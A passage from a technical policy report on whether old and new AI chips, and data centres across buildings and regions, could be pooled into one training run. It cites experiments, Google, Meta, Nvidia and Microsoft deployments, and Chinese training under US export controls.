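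If the developer gives each new chip 2.5 times as much work as each old one, all of them finish together and the pool does up to 350,000 units. The most that the old chips can add is:

**largest possible addition = total speed of old chips ÷ total speed of new chips**

In this example, mixing can add at most 40 percent, so it helps only if the pool keeps more than 71 percent (250,000 ÷ 350,000) of its ideal speed. A wider gap in speed between the chips leaves less room for error. In a run that uses 8-bit decimals, an A100 runs at only 0.16 times the speed of an H100. Adding 100,000 A100s to 100,000 Blackwells would raise the total speed by at most 6 percent, and a slightly uneven split of the work would cancel that gain.

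The developer also has to know the chips' real speeds. If the old chips in the example run 10 percent slower than planned, every update takes 11 percent longer and the pool's output drops from 350,000 to 315,000.

### Differences besides speed

The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the A100 and for the Hopper and Blackwell chips that make up most of the company's share of the stock.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Smallest decimal format | Memory | Memory speed | Link to chips in the same server, each way |
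|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 bits | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 300 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 8 bits | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 450 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 | 8 bits | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 450 GB/s |
| B200 | 2,250–2,500 | 4 bits | about 190 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B300 | 2,250–2,500 | 4 bits | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

**Memory** matters because a chip that takes on more of a model's layers has to store them. A B200 has about 2.5 times the speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the memory, so the two are fairly easy to combine. An H100, by contrast, is more than three times as fast as an A100 but has no more memory. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) shows that speed and memory used to grow together. Nvidia's T4, V100 and A100 all had about 4 trillion FLOP per second for each gigabyte. The H100 has 12.4 trillion, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, has 1.5 trillion.

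Differences in **number formats** can make a mixed cluster slower than its newer chips alone. If a developer adds A100s to a run on H100s and switches everything to 16 bits, an A100 and an H100 together have a peak speed of 1,301 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100 alone in 8 bits. Each generation could use its own format, but the experiments described below include no reported test of that. The same problem arises between Hoppers and Blackwells if a run uses 4-bit floating-point numbers, which only the Blackwells support.

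The speed of the **links** between chips limits how finely they can divide the work. Chips within older servers exchange data more slowly, and the link between an old server and a new one is usually much slower than the links inside either. In one test cluster described below, the H100s could exchange 450 gigabytes per second with each other but only 25 with the A100s in the next server.

**Communication software** from Nvidia and AMD has similar commands for combining gradients, but neither maker's library can exchange data with the other's chips. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried two ways around this in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*. The simpler one sends everything through the servers' ordinary processors, which takes extra time because the data has to be copied out of GPU memory and back. In the faster one, the ordinary processors set up each transfer, but the data moves straight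 from a GPU's memory to the network card. To combine gradients, each maker's chips first add up their own using that maker's library, and the two groups then exchange the totals. Training often hung during development and took a lot of debugging to make stable.

### Uneven batches

The simplest remedy is to run each copy of the model on one kind of chip and give the faster copies more text. The copies then average their gradients, weighted by how much text each processed, so every piece of text counts equally and the result is the same as with an even split.

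Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, built a training system around this idea, though it also allows different chips within one copy of the model. The system assigns the batch a little at a time, each time to the copy where the extra work would delay the finish least. A copy can process its share in small pieces, one after another, so a larger share takes more time but no more memory. Uneven batches therefore suit chips like the H100 and the A100, which differ more in speed than in memory.

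Yu and colleagues compared methods of dividing training work between two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, after limiting the faster version's memory. When they divided layers unevenly, the slowest chip took 1.11 to 1.87 times as long as the fastest, depending on how badly memory and speed were mismatched. With uneven batches, it took at most 1.17 times as long.

The number of text sequences in a batch limits how finely it can be split. Yu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's batch contained at least 251 times as many sequences as the model had layers. But a large pool has to spread its batch over many copies. Meta's batch of 16 million tokens held about 2,000 sequences, or 16 for each of its 128 copies. A pool of 200,000 chips with 128 chips per copy would have about 1,560 copies, so each would get only one or two sequences from the same batch. Giving every old copy two sequences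 and every new one five would take a batch of about 45 million tokens, which is realistic but nearly three times the size of Meta's. Alternatively, the developer could make the copies equally fast by using 320 chips in each old copy and 128 in each new one.

### Uneven layers and sequences

A developer can instead mix chips within one copy of the model by giving the faster ones more layers. The copy works as a pipeline that processes its share of the batch in pieces, and the time for one update is roughly:

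**time = time for one piece to pass through every stage + (number of pieces − 1) × time of slowest stage**

With eight stages that each need one second per piece, an update of 64 pieces takes 8 + 63 = 71 seconds. If one stage needs 1.2 seconds per piece, the update takes about 84 seconds, 18 percent longer, although the other seven stages are as fast as before.

The stages are hard to balance because the model is divided into whole layers. A model with 40 layers and eight stages has five layers per stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20 percent. Memory limits also often prevent the ideal split. For a model with 175 billion parameters on two versions of the Ascend chip, Yu and colleagues found that existing methods of dividing layers left the slowest chip taking up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest. When they ignored the memory limits, the imbalance across their models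 was only 9 to 13 percent.

A chip can free some memory through recomputation, which means discarding the intermediate results of its layers and calculating them again when it needs them for the gradient. This takes more time, but Meng and colleagues' system can turn recomputation on for only the stages whose chips are short of memory, so the other stages avoid the extra work.

Chips can also split the work of processing a very long text. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an operation called attention compares each token with the ones before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Each chip can take part of the text and some of the attention heads, which are separate sets of comparisons. *HEXISEQ* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave H100s longer stretches of text and more heads than A100s, and kept the heaviest data exchanges within servers.

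On 8 to 16 GPUs, this was 11 percent faster on average than the best of three even splits, and 19 percent faster at most. If chip speed were the only limit, a perfect split across equal numbers of H100s and A100s, with the H100s three times as fast, would be about twice as fast as an even one. The chips' peak speeds evidently weren't the main limit in this test, and the 25-gigabyte link between the servers may have slowed every method.

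### Planners that search for a split

A developer has to decide together how to group the chips and how to divide the model's layers and each batch among them. *TANGRAM* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a 40-layer model on 512 GPUs, using two types of GPU instead of one multiplies the number of possible plans by about 10¹³. Planning software handles this by measuring how long each type of chip takes to run a single layer, estimating the speed of many plans from those measurements, and discarding plans that would run out of memory.

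Tangram sorts the chips into "islands" of similar, well-connected GPUs. For each island, it uses an existing planner for identical chips to work out how to run different slices of the model. It then joins the slices into a balanced pipeline. The existing planners are useful because they support memory-saving methods that most planners for mixed clusters leave out.

The order of the islands in the pipeline can greatly affect training speed. Early stages hold more intermediate results, so they need more memory. On a cluster of eight H100s and eight A100s, an update of the 32-layer Mixtral model took 23 seconds with Tangram's plan but 54 seconds with the A100s at the front.

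*Heddle* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning on simulated clusters to train a planner, with each plan's estimated training speed as the reward. The trained planner takes seconds to plan for a new mixture of the same chip types, while some other planners used up their 10-minute limit. Fast planning is valuable when chips join or leave the pool. On a small cluster, switching to a new plan stopped training for about 20 seconds.

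The table summarizes the tests on real hardware.

| System | Mixed chips | Model size (parameters) | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, Yu and colleagues | 4 to 1,024 Ascend 910Bs, two versions at a time | 350 million to 175 billion | Metis and HexiScale, two planners for mixed chips | 1.2 to 2 times as fast |
| ETH, Yu and colleagues | Up to 64 A100s and RTX 3090s | 350 million to 13 billion | The same | 1.4 to 1.95 times as fast |
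| Tangram, Tao and colleagues | 16 T4s and V100s | 6.7 billion | Metis and Sailor, another planner for mixed chips | 2.1 times as fast on average |
| HexiSeq, Liang and colleagues | 8 to 16 H100s and A100s | 3 to 13 billion | Best of three even splits | 1.11 times as fast on average |
| Heddle, Kim and colleagues | Up to 19 workstation GPUs of three types | 2.7 billion | Best of the competing planners | 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast |
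| MemX, Meng and colleagues | 20 GPUs | 7 to 70 billion | Four other planners | Only one to identify the fastest plan; predictions off by 12% on average |
| Direct transfer, Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | 7 and 8 billion | 8 H200s | 94% and 98% of the throughput, probably per GPU |

### Mixed clusters against the new chips alone

Most of these baselines are other ways of running the same mixed chips, so "twice as fast" may mean only that the other planner did badly. A developer deciding whether to pool needs to know whether the mixture outperforms the new chips alone, and only a few of the results help answer that question.

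Tao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on four A100s, at 32 seconds per update. Adding eight V100s cut this to 20 seconds, making training 1.6 times as fast. The V100s raised the cluster's peak speed by 80 percent, so the mixed cluster reached about 89 percent of its ideal speed. If the pool of 200,000 chips did equally well, it would produce about 311,000 units, or 24 percent more than the new chips alone. This is a big extrapolation from 12 GPUs, but it gives an idea of what good planning can achieve.

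Tao and colleagues then added four more V100s, with half the memory and a slower connection, and got no further speedup. Tangram left them out of its plan. In another test, on a 7.1-billion-parameter model, Tangram left out the T4s and used only V100s. The update took 5.8 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds with a planner that used every chip.

Heddle's hardware test gave similar results. Kim and colleagues started a job on three GPUs and added four more every five minutes. Heddle kept its old plan after two of the four additions, and with all 19 GPUs available it dropped the four slowest. Each of three competing planners responded to at least one addition with a plan that made training 12 to 33 percent slower. A pool can therefore contain more chips than are worth using.

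Hu and colleagues report that their mixed system of AMD and Nvidia GPUs reached 98.2 percent of an all-Nvidia system's throughput with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 94.4 percent with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. The mixed system had 16 GPUs and the all-Nvidia system had eight. The percentages probably compare average throughput per GPU, which the team says it tuned the layer split to maximize. If they compare total throughput, doubling the number of chips made training slower.

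On that reading, the 16 GPUs together did 1.96 and 1.89 times the work of the eight H200s. The AMD server alone ran at about 97 and 92 percent of the Nvidia server's speed, so combining the servers lost at most 2 percent of their total output. This is good evidence that two makers' chips can work together, but it is little evidence about stragglers, because the two kinds of chip were almost equally fast. Hu and colleagues also mixed makers only between pipeline stages, where each chip just passes results to its neighbor, and used a single maker's chips within each group that combines gradients.

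Meng and colleagues describe a pipeline of chips from two unnamed vendors, X and Y, that seems to have failed badly. They used it to train the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Dividing the layers by speed gave X 21 of them, more than its memory could hold. Giving X eight layers and Y 24 worked, but at only 55 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 70 trillion for X alone and 86 trillion for Y alone. They compare the 55 trillion with the combined 156 trillion and conclude that the mixture wasted 65 percent of the available computing power.

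The loss was probably smaller. Y runs at 86 trillion FLOP per second and limits the pipeline, so the pair completes 32 layers in the time Y takes to complete 24. The pair should therefore reach about 115 trillion FLOP per second, or 57 trillion per chip. The measured 55 trillion is very close to this, so it is probably also an average per chip. If so, the pair reached about 110 trillion, a loss of 30 percent, and was still faster than either chip alone.

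### How far the tests reach

Excluding production runs in China, the largest mixed cluster in these experiments had 1,024 chips, 512 each of two Ascend versions from the same maker. The faster version had only 1.34 times the peak speed of the slower one. The largest test of chips whose speeds differed by more than a factor of two used 64 GPUs. Tests that combined generations of Nvidia's data center chips used at most 32 chips, and those that combined chips from two makers used 16 and 20.

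A thousand chips are enough to test how to divide the work within one copy of a model, since each copy of the largest Llama 3 used 128 GPUs. A large pool would repeat that arrangement many times, so the methods for balancing a copy should carry over fairly well, at least for models of that size. Tests at this scale can't show how thousands of unequal copies would behave when they exchange gradients, or how often chip failures and slowdowns would force changes to a balanced plan. At Meta's failure rate, a pool of 200,000 chips would have an interruption about every 15 minutes.

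Simulations don't fill this gap. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 512 GPUs, but they could check their speed estimates only on their 19-GPU hardware, where the average error was 6 percent. Liang and colleagues simulated a mixed cluster that came within about 0.5 percent of the speed of a uniform one with similar total computing power. But the mixed clusters in that comparison got more than 90 percent of their computing power from H100s, so a poor split of the remaining work would have slowed training only slightly.

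There is also little evidence on model quality. Yu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 2,000 updates and found that loss differed by about 0.1 percent between mixed and uniform clusters. This is reassuring and consistent with the theory that uneven batches shouldn't change the result, but the test was much shorter than Llama 3's training, which took about a million updates.

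### Giving old and new chips different jobs

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training on the new chips and using the old ones for everything else. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that serving customers and running experiments takes 100,000 of the pool's 350,000 units. The old chips can do all of that work, which leaves the new chips' 250,000 units for training. Using both kinds in the training run couldn't make more units available for training, because the other work would still take 100,000.

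Mixing helps only when the other work needs less computing than the old chips can provide. If that work needed 50,000 units, a perfect mixture would leave 300,000 for training, 20 percent more than the new chips alone. Most developers probably do more other work than that. Dean guessed, as quoted earlier, that training runs take about 40 percent of a leading company's computing, which leaves 60 percent for other uses. By October 2025, Hoppers provided about 40 percent of the computing power of all the Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had sold, and that share has since fallen. An owner with this mixture could keep its Hoppers fully occupied with other work without putting any of them in the training run.

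Old chips can also generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. If rollouts take four times as much computing as training, as in INTELLECT-2, the example pool would need 280,000 units for rollouts and 70,000 for training. The old chips could generate rollouts full-time alongside most of the new ones, and training updates would not have to wait for old chips to calculate gradients. Even if rollouts took only half as much computing as training, they would need more computing than the old chips could supply.

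Old chips also lag new ones less in generating text than in training. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can generate text. An A100 has about 60 percent of an H100's memory speed, but only 32 percent of its peak speed in 16-bit training and 16 percent in a run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. The advantage shrinks when a chip answers many requests at once, because it can use each read of the weights for all of them.

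The old chips still need enough combined memory to hold the model. The 16-bit weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model would fill 50 A100s, leaving no room for working data. A model can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer on different chips or in different number formats, so training on the old chips' rollouts may require a correction. None of the mixed-chip experiments above tested this division of labor. INTELLECT-2, which used separate machines for generating rollouts and for training, comes closest.

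Dividing jobs this way doesn't help a government or company that wants to stop nearly all other work and put every chip into one pretraining run, which would have to mix generations. The developer could keep each copy of the model on one kind of chip and let the copies train at their own pace between exchanges, as in Google's test with two types of TPU.

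## Training systems that already span buildings, regions and chip types

Google has trained frontier models across several data centers since 2023, so exchanging gradients between buildings is an established method. There is much less evidence on training across sites hundreds of kilometers apart, and hardly any on large runs that mix chip generations.

### Google's Gemini runs

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, on groups of TPU v4 chips called SuperPods in more than one data center. According to Google's *Gemini* (2023), the chips within a SuperPod shared one copy of the model, and the SuperPods exchanged gradients in ordinary synchronous training. Google's existing network was fast enough for this.

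Google trained Gemini 2.5 the same way, using pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips as the groups (Gemini Team, *Gemini 2.5*, 2025). Epoch AI describes the buildings as nearby, but Google has not disclosed the distance between them or the number of pods. Two pods, the fewest possible, would have 17,920 chips and match the 16-bit speed of about 8,300 H100s. The run probably used many more chips, since hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, it would take about 100,000 chips to cause even two interruptions an hour, although TPUs may fail at a different rate.

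When part of a pod failed, the run continued without it at about 97 percent of full speed. The run lost tens of seconds per interruption, compared with at least 10 minutes if it had waited for replacement machines. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, and about half of the remaining time went to adjusting to these failures. That would be consistent with four 30-second interruptions an hour. With 10-minute waits, four interruptions would have stopped training for 40 minutes of every hour.

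About 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats, mostly because engineers went back to fix problems with the model, so roughly 89 percent of the time produced lasting progress. Neither percentage measures how much distance slowed training, because a chip can be computing and still run more slowly than it would in a single building.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the 93 percent with 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. It also describes hardware that would help with pooling inside a site. Since TPU v4, optical switches have let Google assemble a job from racks of 64 chips anywhere in a pod and use each rack as soon as it is ready. An older TPU v3 system was unusable until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place. This flexibility would also help a developer that freed its chips a few racks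 at a time.

### Sites a thousand kilometers apart

Nvidia tested how distance affects training performance. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Oracle's Chicago data center, and then on the same number of GPUs divided equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The split run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site throughput, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent.

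The two sites exchanged gradients in three steps. The GPUs at each site first combined their own gradients, leaving each GPU with part of that site's total. They then added these parts to the matching parts from the other site and shared the results within each site. The software sent the gradients in chunks while the GPUs were still computing, which kept much of the delay from slowing training.

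A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites. Light in glass fiber should travel 1,000 kilometers and back in 10 milliseconds, so the cable probably followed a longer route or the network equipment added delay. Delay estimates based on straight-line distance can therefore be too low by a factor of two, though this matters little in a run whose updates take several seconds.

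If the result carried over to two equal sites, each with its own full cluster, linking them would give about 1.92 times the computing power of one. But the test used only 3,072 GPUs, less than a fifth of the number Meta used for Llama 3. A pool with 100 times as many chips would need much larger batches or a much faster link to do as well. The test was also a demonstration by a company that sells the equipment, and it compared training speed, not finished models.

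Microsoft has built a network for far larger runs over a similar distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes sites with hundreds of thousands of GPUs that share their results and update one model together.

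Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together, but its announcements report neither a completed run across them nor an efficiency figure. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet." Google had already trained across data centers by then, but apparently over much shorter distances. Microsoft has also published a benchmark result for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,192 GPUs of the type used at Fairwater. Microsoft credits the result to fast links within and between racks, so it doesn't show how well training would work between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

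Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber to its network in a year, increasing the total by more than a quarter. Cable owners usually count each strand separately, so the cable routes are probably much shorter. Some of the fiber was new, and some was fiber that Microsoft had bought years earlier and reused. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis put Microsoft's deals with fiber companies at more than $10 billion. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for its hypothetical ring of 23 sites, though Microsoft's deals may cover much more than one training network.

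A company that had invested in such links before a cutoff could pool its chips quickly, though it would already have part of the benefit of pooling. Owners that hadn't planned links would have to find spare fiber and equipment, and we can't tell from Microsoft's experience how long that would take when everyone else wanted them too.

### One cluster in several buildings

Meta has published the most detail about clusters that span more than one building. In 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each sized to use all the power in one data center building. It then emptied five production data centers on one campus and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s there "in a matter of months" (Meta, 2025). Converge Digest adds that Meta had to move the existing workloads elsewhere, dig trenches for fiber, quadruple the network's capacity and design robots to move the racks.

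This is a useful precedent for clearing space after a cutoff, but Meta was making room for new H100s, so it reused the buildings and their power supply, not the existing chips. It also owned the whole campus and could send the displaced work to its other data centers. A government doing the same with several companies' buildings would have nowhere to send that work unless the companies cooperated.

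*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports a test on 98,304 of Meta's H100s in four buildings. The hardware was probably part of the 129,000-GPU cluster, since both average about 25,000 GPUs per building. The test used 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each trained on 8,192 GPUs in a single building. The copies exchanged only gradients with each other.

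A message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, and the links between buildings could carry only about 36 percent of the traffic that the GPUs could generate. Even so, each GPU sustained about 450 trillion FLOP per second, or 45 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak. That is slightly better than Llama 3's training achieved on a sixth as many GPUs. Each update took about 20 seconds, which left ample time to exchange data between buildings. The test was short and didn't produce a finished model, but it is the best published evidence that ordinary synchronous training stays fast on around 100,000 GPUs as long as none of them fail.

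*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster Meta has since built, with 83,000 GB200 GPUs (a Blackwell model) on one network in a 150-megawatt data center. At 2.5 H100e per GPU, that is about 208,000 H100e. The cluster occupies five buildings, according to *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026), so engineers already treat several buildings as one cluster.

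Prometheus, Meta's one-gigawatt cluster in Ohio, is a closer match to a pool of whatever is available. Meta spread it over several of its standard buildings, weatherproof tents and neighboring rented data centers. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer of switches that connects buildings with two different network designs. This layer can also connect regions, at 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair. Even 16 petabits per second is more than enough for the two-site example discussed earlier, which needed about 42 terabits per second, or at most about 1,200 terabits per second with small batches.

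Longer cables need switches with more memory, because more data is already in transit when a switch signals the sender to pause, so some switches from existing clusters would not work on long links. Prometheus was still incomplete in February 2026, and these figures describe the network's capacity, not a training run.

| System | Distance | Chips | Exchanged at each update | Efficiency | Status |
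|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | At least 17,920 TPU v5ps | Gradients | 93.4% of time spent computing | Completed frontier run |
| Nvidia's test | About 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | Gradients | Over 96% of single-site throughput | Demonstration |
| Meta's test | Four buildings | 98,304 H100s | Gradients | 45% utilization at 16 bits | Short test |
| Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs planned | Gradients (planned) | None reported | Announced capability |

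### Colossus and other mixed fleets

xAI's Colossus in Memphis grew in stages and ended up with several kinds of chip. By xAI's account, the company built the first stage, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days in 2024 and doubled it in another 92. Elon Musk, who founded the company, said in July 2025 that the cluster had 230,000 GPUs for training its Grok models, including 30,000 GB200s. If the other 200,000 were H100s and H200s, that comes to 275,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 for the site.

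Musk's description of Colossus as a single supercluster doesn't establish that one training run used all its chip generations together. xAI could have trained on the Hoppers (H100s and H200s), which have the same peak speed, and used the faster Blackwells for other work. Training Grok 4 didn't require the Blackwells, since 200,000 Hoppers could supply the estimated 246 million H100-hours in 51 days.

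The speed of construction is also a poor guide to what would happen after a cutoff, because xAI expanded the site with new chips as they arrived, without taking capacity from anyone else's cluster.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) presents the Fairwater network as a way to connect "different generations of supercomputers." Microsoft says the purpose is to send each kind of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data, to the machines that suit it. This is closer to giving old and new chips different jobs than to splitting one pretraining run among them. Google similarly used two types of TPU to train its first Gemini models, choosing between them according to the size of the model.

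Meta installs five or six kinds of hardware a year and reports that the variety makes jobs hard to move around and leaves some machines underused. In September 2025 it was still calling for software and standards that would let jobs run across different chips in different places. If one of the world's largest owners of AI accelerators hadn't solved this within its own fleet, a pool drawn from several companies would probably need months of engineering before it could run one job on all its chips.

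### How interruptions grow with the cluster

Meta's engineers cut their rate of interruptions about 50-fold after they began training language models on thousands of GPUs, and the rate has kept falling since Llama 3. Llama 3's training had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or 3.8 per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues recorded a rate of 2.3 in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job used twice as many GPUs as Llama 3's but was interrupted only slightly more often, about every 2.6 hours, and it spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

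ByteDance has reached similar results on smaller clusters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97 percent useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs and 55 percent utilization in a separate run on 12,288. Companies rarely write about runs that went badly, so typical results may be worse than any of these.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. On Meta's hardware, reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. The first update after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A complete restart with 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes.

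Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each restart took ten minutes, 44 percent of the time would be left for training. Their method trains 12 copies of the model. When a GPU fails, the method drops the copy running on it, continues training the other 11, and lets the dropped copy rejoin when it is ready. They calculate that this would raise training time to 80 percent. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing and restoring copies had no clear effect on the finished models.

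Both percentages are uncertain. The 80 percent assumes that each failure stalls training for a total of three minutes, which seems to depend on two fixes the team had not yet tested at full scale. In the actual test, the stalls totaled about 4.7 minutes, which would give 72 percent. But a failure every 18 minutes is nearly three times the rate per server that the team measured on 32,000 GPUs. At the measured rate, failures would come every 50 minutes, and useful time would be about 80 percent with full restarts and 93 percent with the new method and three-minute stalls.

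A pool of a million GPUs would fail about every five minutes even at the lower rate. A run that needed 10 minutes to restart would make almost no progress, and three-minute stalls would take up 60 percent of the time. If the run lost 30 seconds to each failure, in line with what Google reports for Gemini 2.5, it would lose about 10 percent of its time. A pool of that size would need recovery as fast as Google's, or copies that don't wait for each other, as in Google's simulation of failures at 1.2 million chips.

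## Chinese developers under export controls

China is the closest real case of AI developers being unable to buy the best chips freely, because the United States has restricted chip sales there since 2022. Chinese developers have responded mainly by training efficient models on a few thousand good chips each, and there is little sign that any of them combined scattered chips to run larger training jobs. The case is only a partial guide to a full cutoff, because new chips kept arriving by several routes.

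### How tight the restrictions were

The first controls stopped sales of the A100 and H100, so Nvidia made weaker versions for China. The H800 had the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. After the United States barred the H800 too in 2023, Nvidia sold the much slower H20.

The US later loosened its policy. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia could ship at most half as many H200s to China as it shipped to US customers for domestic use.

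Beijing then became the main obstacle. It restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval in November 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license but that there were few orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

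The 600,000 figure may be too high, or it may include chips that Nvidia hasn't yet booked as sales. At about $28,200 each, Nvidia's price for a Hopper in fiscal 2025, 600,000 chips would be worth $17 billion, seven times the quarter's licensed sales. If the figure is right, those chips have more than four times the computing power of Alibaba's Zhangbei site, and about as much as China could get by pooling half of what its companies owned at the end of 2025. If China's government is leaving them in storage, it isn't acting as if it faced a cutoff.

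Chinese companies also had three other sources of chips:

- **Domestic production**, led by Huawei's Ascend chips.
- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, as Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* relays.
- **Renting abroad.** A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but didn't say whether that covered renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centers serving Chinese customers then spread across Southeast Asia. One installation in Malaysia, meant for ByteDance, was to have about 36,000 Blackwells. That is 90,000 H100e, or 70 percent of the Zhangbei site.

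A US rule aimed at chip rentals by Chinese companies took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives these companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." This measure is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

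The limit also applies across "linked data centers" that share workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by spreading a run over several small sites. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The rule came too late to affect any of the training runs described below.

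### A national network for idle chips

The Chinese government has planned to share computing power between regions since 2022, when it launched the East Data, West Computing program. The program designates eight regional hubs and is meant to send work from the crowded east to inland provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Local governments and companies then built more data centers than they could fill. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that officials were planning a national service to sell the surplus.

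Such a service would match each job to a site with free chips. A small company might rent 500 accelerators in Gansu, but the service wouldn't combine chips in Gansu and Guizhou to train one model. It could still help a large run indirectly by moving small jobs away from a big site. The idle capacity is also less useful than it sounds, because many of the sites are small and hold chips from several makers.

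In December 2025, Chinese media reported that a state-backed research network, the Future Network Test Facility, could join data centers up to 2,000 kilometers apart and run them at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. The figure comes from the project's leaders, and no technical paper supports it. By comparison, Nvidia kept 96 percent of single-site efficiency over 1,000 kilometers.

The distance is plausible, because 2,000 kilometers of fiber adds only about 10 milliseconds of delay. But the claim is little help in judging a large pool unless the project publishes the number of chips and the speed of the links.

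### Large runs on domestic chips

The largest reported training run on Chinese hardware, by number of chips, produced LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators but hasn't named their maker, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that the run used Huawei's communication software, which suggests the chips were Huawei Ascends.

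Meituan's claim has some independent support. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looked for traces of Nvidia hardware in published models. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processing units the GPU has, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished weights. LongCat-2.0 had no Nvidia pattern, which fits Meituan's account but doesn't prove it.

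Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's description page, gives enough detail to estimate the size of the run. It puts pretraining at more than 35 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a quarter of the compute Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, on three times as many chips. The page also says that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days." If that means at least two million, each chip averaged no more than 58 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 400 trillion for Meta's H100s. The real speed may have been higher, because the accelerator-days may include experiments and restarts, and the formula leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require. But even at twice the estimated speed, each chip would have done less than a third of the work of one of Meta's, so the cluster was much less powerful than its 50,000 chips suggest.

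In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, at more than 50 percent utilization. It reported 30 percent utilization for a sparse model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Sparse models exchange more data between chips, which probably explains much of the difference.

Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links, and by the company's ratings their combined 16-bit speed is about that of 300 H100s. Huawei designed the chips, servers and network to work together, so the system is poor evidence that engineers could get similar performance by connecting Ascends already installed in ordinary servers.

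Other published runs on domestic chips are smaller:
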